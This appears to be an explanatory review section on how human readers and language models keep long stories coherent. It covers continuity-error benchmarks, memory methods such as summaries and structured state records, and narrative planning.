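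The ratings are also hard to interpret because a story with one inconsistency about lunch is still mostly coherent, so a rating of 6 out of 7 isn't absurd. The true-or-false question partly addresses this, but the researchers compared the models with people only on reading times. Given the illusion of knowing, human ratings of the same stories might also be less sensitive than human reading times. Asking both people and models for a verdict after every sentence would make the comparison fairer.

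Written reasoning did not solve the problem, and it sometimes caused false alarms. Qwen3 8B, for example, found it "a bit odd" that a character called Bill exercised before and after his walks. It still separated the two versions much better than the other small models did. All six models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and four are small, so the scores are poor evidence about current frontier systems.

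### Traits and settings

De Langis and colleagues sorted the conflicts into two types. In 15 pairs, a character violated an established trait, as Mary does. In the other 10, an event clashed with its setting, as when Tim puts on faded jeans for a formal restaurant. The models appeared more sensitive to clashes with a setting. The researchers suggest this is because models can use general knowledge about restaurants but can learn that Mary is a vegetarian only from the story.

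This would be an important weakness if confirmed, because a novel consists largely of facts that are true only in that novel. But the evidence is thin. In the psychologists' stories, Llama 3.1 70B's average perplexity rose by 5.4 for traits and by 15.3 for settings, but the setting sentences were already harder to predict. In proportion, the rises were almost the same, at 86% and 96%. The proportional rise was larger for settings in four of the six models and for traits in the other two. Proportions are the better measure here because work linking predictability to reading times uses the logarithm of the probability. The probes also did better on settings, but they had only 10 and 15 pairs to learn from.

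Human readers showed no such asymmetry, according to the paper. They spent an average of 1,968 milliseconds on the key sentence in setting stories and 1,914 in trait stories, which is not a reliable difference. But these averages combine the coherent and incoherent versions, so they don't show whether a conflict slowed readers more in one type of story than in the other. The researchers had too little data to test that.

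### What counts as a continuity error

A test of whether models can find errors needs a definition of an error. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, offer a formal one. Let F be the set of statements that are true in a story, and φ one of them. Then φ is a continuity error if the other statements together imply that it is false:

F without φ ⟹ not φ

This misses the key in the river because no sentence says that keys stay where they fall. Ahuja and colleagues therefore add whichever of the reader's background beliefs hold in the story. They decide which ones do with a rule from the philosopher David Lewis. A belief holds if some world where the story and the belief are both true is closer to the world as readers believe it to be than any world where the story is true and the belief is false. Conan Doyle never says that Baker Street is nearer to Paddington Station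 than to Waterloo, but it's true in the Sherlock Holmes stories because nothing in them suggests that London is laid out differently.

The definition has a logical flaw. In standard logic, contradictory statements imply every statement. Suppose Ines is an only child in one chapter of a novel and has a brother in another, and it rains one Sunday. The two statements about Ines contradict each other, so they imply that it didn't rain that Sunday. Under the definition, the rain then counts as a continuity error, as does every other statement in the novel. Ahuja and colleagues recognise that standard logic is too strict for stories that contradict themselves, but leave the remedy to other work.

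A simple fix is to look for the smallest groups of statements that can't all be true. In the Ines novel, one such group has three statements: Tomas dropped the key in the river, nothing brought it back, and Ines later opened the box with it. Removing any one of them resolves the conflict, so logic alone doesn't show that chapter 20 is the mistake. The novelist could just as well rewrite chapter 7.

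The definition works for stories with liars, provided that F contains only what is true in the story. If Tomas tells Ines that the key is safe at home, F should record only that he said so. Some of the models that Ahuja and colleagues tested got this wrong. GPT-4o reported a continuity error in a folktale where a crafty merchant promises a woman a generous supply of food for a pearl and never delivers it. In another folktale, a man scares off trolls by pretending that a traveller's white bear is his own cat and has had seven kittens, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected that the bear belonged to someone else.

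Whether a fairy tale contradicts itself depends on which beliefs about the real world carry over into the story. In one tale, a talking dog named Kulloo asks his master to bury him carefully because he will one day save his master's life again. Kulloo dies and later appears in court to give evidence. Readers normally believe that dead dogs stay dead, but Kulloo's request gives them good reason to drop that belief. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called his return an error. Lewis's rule is less helpful when a tale relies on genre alone. Because the rule compares the story with the real world, it doesn't explain why readers of fairy tales accept a talking horse without preparation.

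An unreliable narrator is harder still to handle. Suppose Tomas narrates the novel and writes in chapter 7 that he locked the key in his desk. In chapter 14 he lets slip that he hasn't seen it since the day he crossed the bridge. A reader may conclude from the contradiction that he lied in chapter 7, in which case F never included the key being in the desk and the author made no mistake. The definition assumes we already know what is true in the story, but readers of such a novel use its contradictions to find out.

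Some evidence suggests that readers take a source's reliability into account as they read. In *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, people took longer to read sentences that conflicted with general knowledge, and the delay was greater when the source was credible. They spent an average of 3,856 milliseconds on such sentences from a credible source and 3,673 on those from a less credible one. The effect is small, and the conflicts were with general knowledge rather than an earlier part of the story.

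### Finding planted errors

Ahuja and colleagues built their test by introducing contradictions into old stories, most of them fairy tales, myths and legends. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to divide each story into three acts, choose a moderately important fact from the first act, and rewrite the whole story as though that fact were false. They then joined the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. In one resulting story, refugees set out on a late October afternoon but are soon walking through morning mist under blooming branches.

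A model filtered out cases where the changes caused no contradiction, and at least three people checked each of the rest. The final test contains 207 stories with contradictions and 207 originals, averaging about 730 words. The model being tested must decide whether a story contains an error and, if so, pick out the faulty lines and the lines they contradict.

Nine undergraduates studying English did the same task on 50 of the stories. The table compares the students with some of the best models of early 2025. The proportion of intact stories wrongly flagged can be calculated from the other figures.

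| | Accuracy | Broken stories flagged (recall) | Intact stories wrongly flagged | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76% | 64% | 12% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 83% | 31% | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second model checking its answers | 74% | 63% | 15% | 81% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 73% | 87% | 41% | 68% |
| o1, with medium reasoning | 70% | 42% | 2% | 96% |

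The students and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were equally accurate, but the students mostly overlooked details, while Claude more often flagged things that were fine. However, o1 was even more cautious than the students. Half of the stories in the test contain an error, which makes false alarms look less serious than they would be in practice. If only one story in ten contained an error, about 23% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's flags would be right, and about 37% of the students'.

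People checked 37 apparent false alarms from Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the original stories, and a majority accepted eight as real errors. The researchers removed the stories containing those errors before calculating the final scores.

Comparing sentences in isolation doesn't work. A program that checked every pair of sentences for a contradiction found one in essentially every story, whether or not the story really contradicted itself, because sentences that conflict on their own often make sense in context.

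The models did much worse on a second set of 200 fairy tales, each between 1,200 and 4,000 words long. The best, o1, was right 61% of the time, and almost all the others were close to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 77% of the broken stories, but it also flagged about 64% of the intact ones. When a story was broken, it identified the right lines only 33% of the time, compared with 64% in the shorter stories. Longer stories have more pairs of sentences that could conflict, and each pair is another chance for a false alarm, which helps explain the worse results. At 20 words to a sentence, a story of 730 words has about 670 pairs, while one of 2,700 words has about 9,000.

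No people attempted the longer set, so the fall doesn't show that models decline more than human readers do as stories get longer. The planted errors may also differ from those an author would make. A model rewrote the later acts, and some of its additions stand out from the old prose around them, so a reader could suspect them from their style alone. For example, one says that Sir Launcelot's "aloof demeanor" fuels rivalries at court.

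Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are out of date. The test can still be useful, especially in a variant that resembles O'Brien's version of the Mary story with the joke. For this variant, Ahuja and colleagues replaced the intact originals with broken stories to which GPT-4o had added an explanation meant to resolve the error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both did much worse on it. They may have kept flagging conflicts that the story had explained, as O'Brien's readers kept slowing down. But nobody had checked that the explanations worked, so some of the conflicts they flagged may have been real.

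## Remembering the story: full text, summary or record of state

Nobody can hold a whole novel in mind while reading it. The psychologist Nelson Cowan estimated in 2001 that people can keep about four items in mind at once. The exact words of a sentence fade from memory within half a minute. Yet most people can follow a novel to the end, often over several weeks.

Jacqueline Sachs showed in 1967 that people forget the wording of a sentence sooner than its meaning. People listened to short passages, then heard one sentence again and said whether it had changed. In a passage about the telescope, the sentence was "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist." When tested immediately, people noticed almost any change. After another 80 syllables, or about 27 seconds, they still noticed if Galileo had become the sender, but they did little better than chance at detecting a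 change in word order that kept the same meaning.

### How readers manage with so little

Zwaan and Radvansky drew on a 1995 theory by Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch when they suggested that working memory holds only cues to a larger model in long-term memory. Ericsson and Kintsch argued that skilled people can use part of long-term memory almost as if it were working memory. Such people file new information as it arrives under cues they have learned, and a cue then brings the information back in well under a second. One student, a keen runner, learned to repeat about 80 digits after a single hearing by coding groups of them as race times. Ericsson and Kintsch called this long-term working memory and argued that ordinary reading is a skill of the same kind.

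Ericsson and Kintsch's evidence included experiments by Murray Glanzer and colleagues, who interrupted readers after each sentence with an unrelated task that should have cleared the story from working memory. Readers took about a third of a second longer to read the next sentence, but they understood the text just as well. Ericsson and Kintsch concluded that the story was already in long-term memory and that readers only had to recover the cue for retrieving it.

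Jerome Myers and Edward O'Brien gave a different answer in 1998, the resonance account, which O'Brien used to explain the Mary experiments. In their account, new words automatically bring back related material, which can reactivate more in turn, so the reader doesn't have to store anything skilfully.

The two accounts lead to different expectations about what readers will recall when Ines opens the box in chapter 20. Resonance should remind them of chapter 1 more strongly than of the river, since chapter 1 also had the box and the letter. But a reader who had stopped in chapter 7 to wonder how Ines would ever get at her letter would have linked the river to the box, so the box could later remind that reader of the river. The accounts are compatible, because a well-organised memory gives resonance more links to follow. How a reader interprets a scene at the time may therefore matter a good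 deal.

### Having the text and having organised it

A language model with the whole novel in its context window can quote chapter 7 exactly. Attention works a little like resonance, since the current text determines which earlier tokens receive weight. But having access to a sentence doesn't mean the model has worked out what it means for the rest of the story. People forget the exact wording and keep an organised account of events, whereas the models in the box experiments seemed to keep the wording and do much of the organising only when asked a question.

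In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) offer a way to measure the difference. They work for PocketFM, an audio-fiction company, and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 176 questions about five serialised novels. Each question needed evidence from at least two chapters. One was how a suitor's mistake at an airport sets up his later humiliation in a bar. The researchers varied only the material the model was given when it answered.

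| What the model received | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Only the chapters containing the evidence | 100% |
| Extracts from a structured record of the story, chosen to suit the question | 90% |
| Every chapter so far, typically about 80,000 tokens | 85% |
| The same structured record in chapter order, cut off after 12,000 characters | 36% |

With every chapter available, the model failed to find the evidence for 26 questions that it could answer when it had only the right chapters. The 36% came from a record that was organised but had lost about 95% of its content to the cut, usually including the facts that the question needed. The difference between 90% and 85% could be due to chance, so the extracts did about as well as the full text with roughly 3,000 tokens instead of 80,000.

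The record included elaborate labels from literary theory, such as whether a promise was still open or whose point of view a scene was told from. When Saifullah and colleagues removed these labels, accuracy didn't fall. The benefit apparently came from breaking the story into small facts and using the question to choose among them, but a writer starting chapter 20 has no such question to guide the choice.

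### Four ways to supply the past

A program that writes a novel in instalments has to give the model some representation of the earlier chapters. Four options are common, and each can lose details of the story in a different way.

| Method | What the model has when it writes chapter 20 | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | Every sentence of chapters 1 to 19 | Nothing prompts the model to use the sentence about the river |
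| Retrieved passages | A few extracts that match the request | The search returns chapters 1 and 3, where Ines and then Tomas had the key |
| Rewritten summary | One account of the story so far, rewritten after every chapter | A rewrite shortens the loss of the key to "the letter remains locked away" |
| Structured record | Separate entries for characters, events and unfinished business | The model never made an entry for the key, or made a wrong one |

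Giving the model the whole text is also expensive. Belcak and colleagues measured three open models and found that each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much to serve with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

A summary is cheap, but each rewrite is another chance to lose something. Suppose that a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each version. The program writes a version after every chapter from 7 to 19, which makes 13, so the chance that the detail reaches chapter 20 is

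0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51

The 95% figure is invented, and a detail that recurs in later chapters would be more likely to be kept, but the detail at risk is the one that nobody mentions for thirteen chapters. A structured record can instead keep an entry word for word until the model has a reason to change it.

### A record of characters, events and obligations

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, September 2026) describes NSTAgent, a system built around such a record. It uses an existing model without extra training. The model first writes an outline, which then stays fixed. Before each chapter, it receives the original request, the outline and the current record, but none of the earlier prose. It can retrieve earlier text by reading up to three chapters in full and making up to five searches. It can also correct a few earlier passages. After writing the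 chapter, it updates the record.

The record has three parts. The first gives each character's current location, goals, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The second lists past events that may matter later and aren't already in the outline. The third lists obligations, such as a planted clue or a promised confrontation. If the program were writing the Ines novel, its update after chapter 7 might look like this.

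| Part of the record | Before chapter 7 | Update after chapter 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Character: Tomas | Has the key to Ines's box | New snapshot: no longer has the key, knows that it is in the river, wants to hide this from Ines |
| Character: Ines | Wants to read the letter, believes that Tomas has the key | No change |
| Past events | Ines gave Tomas the only key | Add: Tomas dropped the only key in the river and nobody else knows |
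| Obligations | The reader must find out what the letter says | Add: Tomas's secret must come out; Ines needs a way to open the box |

The three parts follow different rules. A new snapshot of a character replaces the old one completely. Past events only accumulate, and obligations stay on the list until the model marks them as settled:

events after = events before ∪ new events

obligations after = (obligations before ∪ new obligations) − settled obligations

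These rules matter for the key because the record has no section for objects. While Tomas has the key, it appears among his possessions. Once it is in the river, its location is recorded only in the list of events and in Tomas's knowledge. A new snapshot of Tomas in chapter 12 could omit the location by mistake, but the list of events would still include it.

The list of obligations also deals with knowing when to look, because the model reads "Ines needs a way to open the box" at the start of every chapter, whether or not anyone has mentioned the key lately. The readers Zwaan and Radvansky describe do something similar when they keep in mind a cue to a character's unmet goal.

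The record is far larger than a person could keep in mind. After one story of 110,700 words, it contained 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open obligations, and ran to about 18,500 words, a sixth of the story's length.

### The record against a summary

Wan and Chen compared NSTAgent with a rolling summary. For each of 100 story prompts, both methods used the same model and the same outline, but the summary method carried forward only a summary of the story so far, which the model rewrote after every chapter. Target lengths ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 words, with 50 of the prompts used at 100,000. A model judge listed the contradictions that appeared in roughly the last 10,000 words of each story. The table gives the average number per 10,000 words, which the paper calls instance CED.

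| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
| 50,000 | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.69 |
| 100,000 | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

At 10,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well with NSTAgent and with the summary. A capable model can apparently fit most of what matters in a short story into a summary. From 20,000 words up, NSTAgent had fewer reported contradictions with both models. Wan and Chen write that its advantage grows with length. This is true for GPT-5.6 Luna, but for DeepSeek the gap barely changes up to 50,000 words and then widens at 100,000. Costs were similar: a 100,000-word DeepSeek story cost $1.32 with NSTAgent and $1.39 with the summary.

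The kinds of error suggest why the summary did worse. In DeepSeek's longest stories, NSTAgent cut mismatches in characters' appearance by about half and confusions over names by about three quarters. Keeping the gist of such facts is not enough, because a name or a date must be exactly right.

In one fantasy story, a summary lost a detail that the plot depended on. The hero carries a prophecy-stone that sings when he meets certain people, and it sings twice in the early chapters. As DeepSeek rewrote the summary, the singing turned into pulsing and humming, until the summary included the claim that the stone "has never sung for him". In the next chapter, the stone was singing for the first time in ages. The summary was 2,644 words long by then, so it had room to record that the stone had sung. In a story by GPT-5.6 Luna, the summary changed a doctor's birth year from 1961 to "approximately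 1963", and near the end she gave her birthday as 6 February 1963. People in Sachs's experiment would have had the same trouble telling one phrasing from another, but a novelist can reread the earlier page.

A record can also preserve a mistake. In another story by GPT-5.6 Luna, the bishop who orders an exorcism is called Armitage in the first chapter and Haldane a few chapters later. The model entered "Haldane" in the record and used that name from then on. Nothing in the system checks a new entry against the earlier text. The model could have searched for the bishop's name, but it hardly ever searched.

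The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because the two methods may also keep different amounts of text. The summary in the story with the doctor had 4,278 words shortly before the end, far fewer than the 18,500 in the record described above. Those figures come from different stories and different models, so they give only a rough idea of the gap. The summariser had no word limit but was told to be concise. A summary allowed to run to a sixth of the story's length might lose fewer details such as birthdays.

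### Taking away one memory at a time

NSTAgent has two kinds of memory, the record and the ability to look back at the text. Wan and Chen removed each in turn and had DeepSeek write stories of 20,000 words. All figures in the table are contradictions per 10,000 words.

| | Full system | Without the record | Without looking back | Rolling summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 8.35 | 9.40 | 9.79 | 10.92 |
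| Abandoned plot threads | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Character memory | 1.07 | 1.49 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Names | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Length of time | 0.94 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 0.99 |
| Geography | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.61 |

Without the record, the model abandoned more plot threads, even though it read and searched the earlier chapters 53 times per story, up from 31. The model can search for an unresolved thread only if it has a reason to look for it.

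The model made more mistakes about how long things took and where places were when it couldn't look back at the earlier text. Both kinds of mistake were about as common without the record of state as with it, so the record seems to have helped little with them. Its snapshot of a character is unlikely to mention that the ride to the coast took two days, so the model has to find the original sentence. Mistakes about names became more common when either the earlier text or the record was unavailable.

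The totals for both removals differ reliably from the full system, but the numbers in the separate rows are small and the paper doesn't test them individually. We also can't tell from 9.40 and 9.79 which memory matters more, because the uncertainty around each is larger than the gap between them. Removing the ability to look back also removed the correction tool, although the model had used that less than once per story. These results are for DeepSeek, which looks back often. GPT-5.6 Luna made about seven reads and almost no searches in a story of this length, so it must have relied mainly on the record and the outline.

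The last two columns give the fairest comparison of a record with a summary, because the model had to work from one or the other without seeing any earlier prose. It made 1.13 fewer contradictions per 10,000 words with the record than with the summary. With the full system it made 2.57 fewer than with the summary, so more than half of that advantage appeared only when the model could also consult the text.

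### Does a writer need the whole text?

Wan and Chen did not test a model that rereads the whole story before each chapter, although 100,000 words would fit easily in the largest context windows. In November 2026, Belcak and colleagues argued in *You don't need long context* that such rereading is unnecessary in general, but none of the thirteen benchmarks on which they tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol involved writing stories.

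One study tested a method it calls compaction on six benchmarks of long tasks, such as fixing software faults or handling a customer's request. Normally the model works with a full history of its actions and their results. With compaction, it writes a brief whenever the history reaches a set length, then starts afresh with only the task and the brief. This kept the context below a limit of between 8,000 and 48,000 tokens, depending on the benchmark. Compared with keeping the full history, scores changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points for Claude and between −3.3 and +4.4 for GPT. On one set of software faults, Claude solved 70.2% when it wrote a new brief after every action and 70.0% with the full history.

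The other seven benchmarks tested question answering on long documents. The model could search files and read short extracts, and compaction was only a fallback. Compared with having the full documents, Claude's results ranged from 0.4 points worse to 40 points better, and GPT's were better on all seven. Smaller models performed less well with compaction. The open model Qwen 3 Coder Next fell from 53.0% to 3.6% on the software faults at the tightest limit.

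The best briefs included a nearly word-for-word copy of the task, the model's current plan and whatever the remaining work would need, rather than a faithful summary. NSTAgent's list of obligations also covers what is still to come, which may be one reason it helps.

But a programmer usually has a better idea than a novelist of what the remaining work will need, because the task is fixed at the start and a test at the end shows whether the repair works. In a novel, the colour of a coat in chapter 2 may identify a murderer in chapter 30. Software also stores its current state, so if a brief leaves out the value of a variable, the model can open the file and find it in one place. To locate Ines's key, it has to trace everything that has happened to the key since chapter 1. Contradictions in code also often cause a crash, whereas chapter 20 still reads smoothly if it gets the key wrong.

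Long-document benchmarks avoid some of these differences, and one even hides its facts in the text of books. But they all supply a question, which gives the model something to search for.

Belcak and colleagues describe a task that compaction is bound to fail. A model is shown a long series of coin tosses and must later report the result of any one of them. A summary of limited size can't hold them all, and no toss looks more important than another. Their solution is to keep the full log where the model can search it. That would work for a novel too, as long as the model searches for the right detail. They accept that their results don't rule out tasks where a long context helps.

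*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares the full text with a record in fiction. Its system, NarraWorld, keeps separate lists of what is true in the story and what each character believes, so it could note that the key is in the river and that Ines thinks Tomas has it. It also links events into scenes and plotlines. In stories of about 8,800 words by GPT-5, a judge reported 0.185 contradictions per 10,000 words with NarraWorld and 0.200 with the full text. Human readers found no real difference either (0.095 and 0.096). Five other memory systems did clearly worse than the full text, at 0.385 to 1.215, though all beat writing with no retrieved memory, at 1.350. These figures aren't comparable with Wan and Chen's because the two studies count errors differently.

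The full-text method fell behind NarraWorld in stories of at least 40,000 words. The judge gave NarraWorld 90.2 out of 100 for overall quality and the full-text method 85.0, and human readers also preferred NarraWorld. The full-text method still did better in the category covering the story's world and coherence. Removing the links between events hurt NarraWorld most, lowering its score to 81.1, while removing the characters' beliefs lowered it to 86.0, so isolated facts were evidently not enough. However, the comparison used only 15 stories per method, all developed from the same five openings.

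*ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a little more support for keeping a record. The system checks each scene against a running memory before accepting it, and removing that memory raised contradictions from 0.13 to 0.75 per 10,000 words. The test used 20 stories with a minimum of 3,000 words, a length at which the model could easily have used the full text instead.

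## Planning ahead and keeping the story's promises

A novelist could remember the first six chapters perfectly and still not know whether Tomas should drop the key in chapter 7, because that depends on chapters that don't exist yet. A reader loses nothing by guessing wrongly about what comes next, but a writer has to choose events for the sake of later ones.

### Questions a story leaves open

After chapter 7, the Ines novel has at least three open questions: what the letter says, how Ines will get at it, and when she will learn what Tomas did. *Narrative Closure* (Carroll, 2007) defines closure as the feeling of finality that readers have when a story has answered all the questions it made salient.

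"Presiding macro-questions" hold a reader's attention through most of the story, as the question of what the letter says does here. Micro-questions concern smaller parts of the story, and they need answers only when the answer to a larger question wouldn't make sense otherwise. How Ines recovers the key is a micro-question that needs an answer, because without it readers couldn't follow how the novel came to reveal the letter's contents.

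An unhappy ending can still provide closure. In an example from *More on narrative closure* (2016), Peter and Mary run away together on a winter night because Mary's father won't let them marry. The story has an ending if they fall into a frozen pond and die, but it just stops if they only hear wolves howling. The same article points out that a story can also feel finished because its theme has become clear. In Kafka's "Give It Up!", a man hurrying to the station asks a policeman the way, and the policeman tells him to give up. The story is about his being lost, so it feels finished even though we never learn whether he reaches the station.

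Carroll accepts that some stories rightly withhold closure. He suggests that the film *Last Year at Marienbad* does so to show how much we rely on questions to follow a story, but he calls the neglect of a boy's troubles in *The Squid and the Whale* careless. A distinction from Klauk, Köppe and Weskott helps separate such cases. A text with closure either fulfils readers' expectations or makes clear that it won't, while a text without closure leaves them in place. If Ines drops the letter, still sealed, into the river, nobody will ever know what it said, but the thread is settled. If the novel never mentions the letter after chapter 7, readers will assume that the author forgot it.

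A program that looks only for contradictions will miss a forgotten plot thread, because it doesn't contradict anything. This is one reason to keep a separate list of obligations, as NSTAgent does.

### Planning before, during and after the draft

Around 1980, Linda Flower and John Hayes asked people to think aloud as they wrote, and proposed that writers move back and forth between planning, turning ideas into sentences, and reviewing the result. Their model included a "monitor", which represented a writer's habit of either planning everything first or planning along the way. Hayes (2012), in *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, explains why he later dropped the monitor and stopped treating planning and revision as separate processes. He dropped the monitor because it looked like a master process, which he and Flower had never intended. He stopped separating out planning because writing a plan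 is itself writing. It involves setting goals, finding ideas and putting them into words, so an outline can contain the same mistakes as a chapter. Revising is also writing, because the writer spots a problem, works out a solution and writes new text.

In 1987, Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguished two ways of writing. In "knowledge telling", a writer puts down whatever the topic and the text so far bring to mind. In "knowledge transforming", working out how to say something changes what the writer thinks, and the writer reshapes the material to suit a goal. Hayes later used essays by American children in grades 1 to 9 to divide knowledge telling into three kinds. In the loosest kind, each statement can pick up on the one before, but the essay has no overall topic: "I like Sam because he has a boat. Boats go on the sea. The sea is cold."

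After sixth grade, most of the essays had a main topic with subtopics. Hayes models these with a stack, where the writer finishes the most recent subtopic before returning to the one beneath it. A novelist can't rely on a stack, because plot threads don't close in such a neat order. The letter is an older thread than Tomas's secret, but either could be settled first.

Galbraith and Baaijen (2018), in *The Work of Writing*, argue that researchers have neglected how much of our knowledge is implicit, and that writers form some of it as they write. If so, even a careful outline will leave out things the novelist discovers only while drafting.

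Novelists differ greatly in how much they plan. John Irving has said that he writes the last sentence of a novel first and works towards it. Stephen King starts with a situation and finds out what happens as he writes, and E. L. Doctorow compared writing to driving at night, when you can see only as far as your headlights. But King also puts a finished draft away for weeks, then rereads it for plot holes. Coherence is a property of the finished text, so a writer can add it in revision. A novelist who reaches chapter 20 and realises that Ines needs her key can go back and add a drought to chapter 15, and because readers come to the drought first, it looks planned.

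Dickens published his novels in instalments, so readers already had the early chapters and he often couldn't go back and change them. For his later novels, he kept working notes on each instalment, in which he asked himself whether to bring a character back now or save them for later.

Revision also helps only if the writer looks for the right problems. Hayes describes studies in which college freshmen fixed spelling and grammar but ignored organisation. After he and David Wallace gave freshmen eight minutes of instruction on what experienced revisers do, their revisions improved dramatically. The students evidently could have done more before the lesson but had too narrow an idea of the task. A writer with the same idea could polish every sentence of chapter 20 and still leave the key in Ines's hand.

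### A plot as a planning problem

Computer scientists used programs to plan stories long before large language models existed. A planning program starts with a description of the world, a desired outcome and a library of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. *Narrative Planning* (Riedl and Young, 2010) describes a planner that works backwards from the outcome. It picks an action that would produce the outcome, then looks for earlier actions that would satisfy that action's preconditions, and so on.

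Suppose the outcome is that Ines has her box open. Opening it requires the key, which she has at the start, so the planner can record a causal link:

start → (Ines has the key) → Ines opens the box

Suppose the author also wants Ines to give the key to Tomas and Tomas to lose it. If Ines gives it away before she opens the box, she no longer has it when she needs it, and the link breaks. This is called a causal threat, and it is the formal version of the continuity error in chapter 20. Ines could open the box before giving the key away, but that would ruin the novel, so the planner needs a later action that returns the key to her. She could find it in the mud if it is in the river and the riverbed is bare, so the planner adds a drought.

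This makes the events possible, but it doesn't give the characters a reason to act. Riedl and Young use the example of an author who wants a king dead and a princess locked in a tower. An ordinary planner may have the princess kill the king and then lock herself in, which satisfies every precondition but makes no sense as a story. They therefore require every action, except accidents and forces of nature, to serve a goal of the character who performs it. An earlier event or the opening situation must also give the character a reason to adopt that goal. The characters' goals can differ from the author's, as the king's presumably do.

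This rule shows a gap in the Ines story. If she gives away the key to stop herself reading the letter, the story needs a reason for her to open the box later. A person can want both to read a letter and to avoid reading it, but Riedl and Young don't let a character commit to conflicting goals at the same time. Something has to change her mind, such as news that her father is dying.

| | Event | Whose goal it serves | What it requires | What it changes |
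|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ines locks the letter in the box | Ines's, to keep herself from reading it | She has the letter and the key | The letter is in the locked box |
| 2 | Ines gives Tomas the key | Ines's, for the same reason | She has the key | Tomas has the key and Ines doesn't |
| 3 | Tomas drops the key in the river | Nobody's (accident) | He has the key | The key is in the river |
| 4 | A drought lowers the river | Nobody's (nature) | Nothing | The river bed is bare |
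| 5 | Ines hears that her father is dying | Nobody's (chance) | Nothing | She has a reason to read the letter |
| 6 | Ines finds the key | Nobody's (chance) | The key is in the river and the bed is bare | Ines has the key |
| 7 | Ines opens the box | Ines's, to read the letter | She has the key and the letter is in the box | She can read the letter |

The news about her father can come before or after the drought, because neither depends on the other.

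The plan has no loose ends, since the planner adds an event only if something later needs it. For the same reason, it leaves out Tomas's secret, which is much of the reason to read the novel. To include it, the author would have to make its discovery part of the outcome. Riedl and Young also acknowledge that their planner can't include a character who tries something and fails, because every goal a character pursues must succeed. That rules out Tomas's fruitless search of the river bed.

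Riedl and Young tested their planner with 32 students, who each read one of two versions of a story loosely based on *Aladdin*, one from their planner and one from an ordinary planner. The students then rated possible answers to questions about why characters acted as they did, on a scale from 1 to 4. Good answers averaged 3.20 with the new planner and 2.99 with the ordinary one, while poor answers averaged 1.19 and 1.30. Both differences were small, and only the one for poor answers was statistically significant. The new planner's version also stated some goals outright, as in "King Jafar wants to marry Jasmine", so readers didn't always have to infer them.

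The search also took about 12 hours to plan this one short story, though most of that time was spent managing the computer's memory. The researchers had to supply a list of suitable goals for each character.

*Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) tested language models on planning tasks from this literature, without a purpose-built search program. A sound sequence of events seems to be the easier part for language models, too. Models of about GPT-4's level could produce causally sound plans for small stories, but giving characters believable intentions and bringing them into conflict required models trained for complex reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.

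### Choosing a word in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but it can prepare for later tokens. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The early choice of rhyme therefore influenced the words before it.

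This shows that a language model can think more than one word ahead. But a rhyme is a single word at the end of a short line, and the first line narrows the choice to a few candidates. A plan for Ines's key has to cover several interdependent events over thirteen chapters. If the model writes the novel in instalments and later receives only a summary of chapter 7, it also loses anything in its activations that the summary left out.

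Researchers could look for longer plans by stopping a model at the end of chapter 7 and having it continue the novel many times. If Ines gets into the box thanks to a drought in some versions, a locksmith in others and a spare key in the rest, the model probably hadn't settled on a solution when it wrote the accident. If every version used the same solution, the result would be harder to interpret, because the model might choose the most obvious one every time.

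### What outlines add, and where they fail

The simplest way to make a model plan is to have it write an outline first. *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation* (Ma, Susilo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 57 papers, reports that starting with a high-level structure and then expanding it improves coherence substantially, especially in long stories. An influential 2022 system had GPT-3 turn a premise into a plan and then draft, revise and edit the story. Its outlines were often too vague to guide longer texts, so a 2023 successor broke each outline into finer levels of detail and added a component to keep the draft faithful to it. Another system writes the opening and closing sentences first and then fills in the middle, much as Irving works towards a last sentence.

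A story can have a structure and still be uninteresting. A 2024 study comparing models with human writers found that the models' stories lacked variety and poorly handled turning points, including major setbacks and climaxes.

Strict faithfulness to an outline can also cause errors. Suppose the outline says that Ines opens her box in chapter 20, but while drafting chapter 7, the model has Tomas drop the key to add drama. If the model then follows the outline, it will produce the continuity error. The outline was sound when the model wrote it, but the draft has since removed one of its preconditions, so either the outline or chapter 7 has to change.

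One solution is to update the outline during writing, as the DOME system does. Li and colleagues compared DOME with asking a model to write the story directly, again with 20 short stories for each method. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, contradictions fell from 1.07 to 0.70 per 10,000 words, but with Qwen3.5-Plus they rose from 0.17 to 0.85. The Qwen increase is from roughly one contradiction to six across all 20 stories, so it could easily be chance. These counts also don't measure whether the updated outlines led to better plots.

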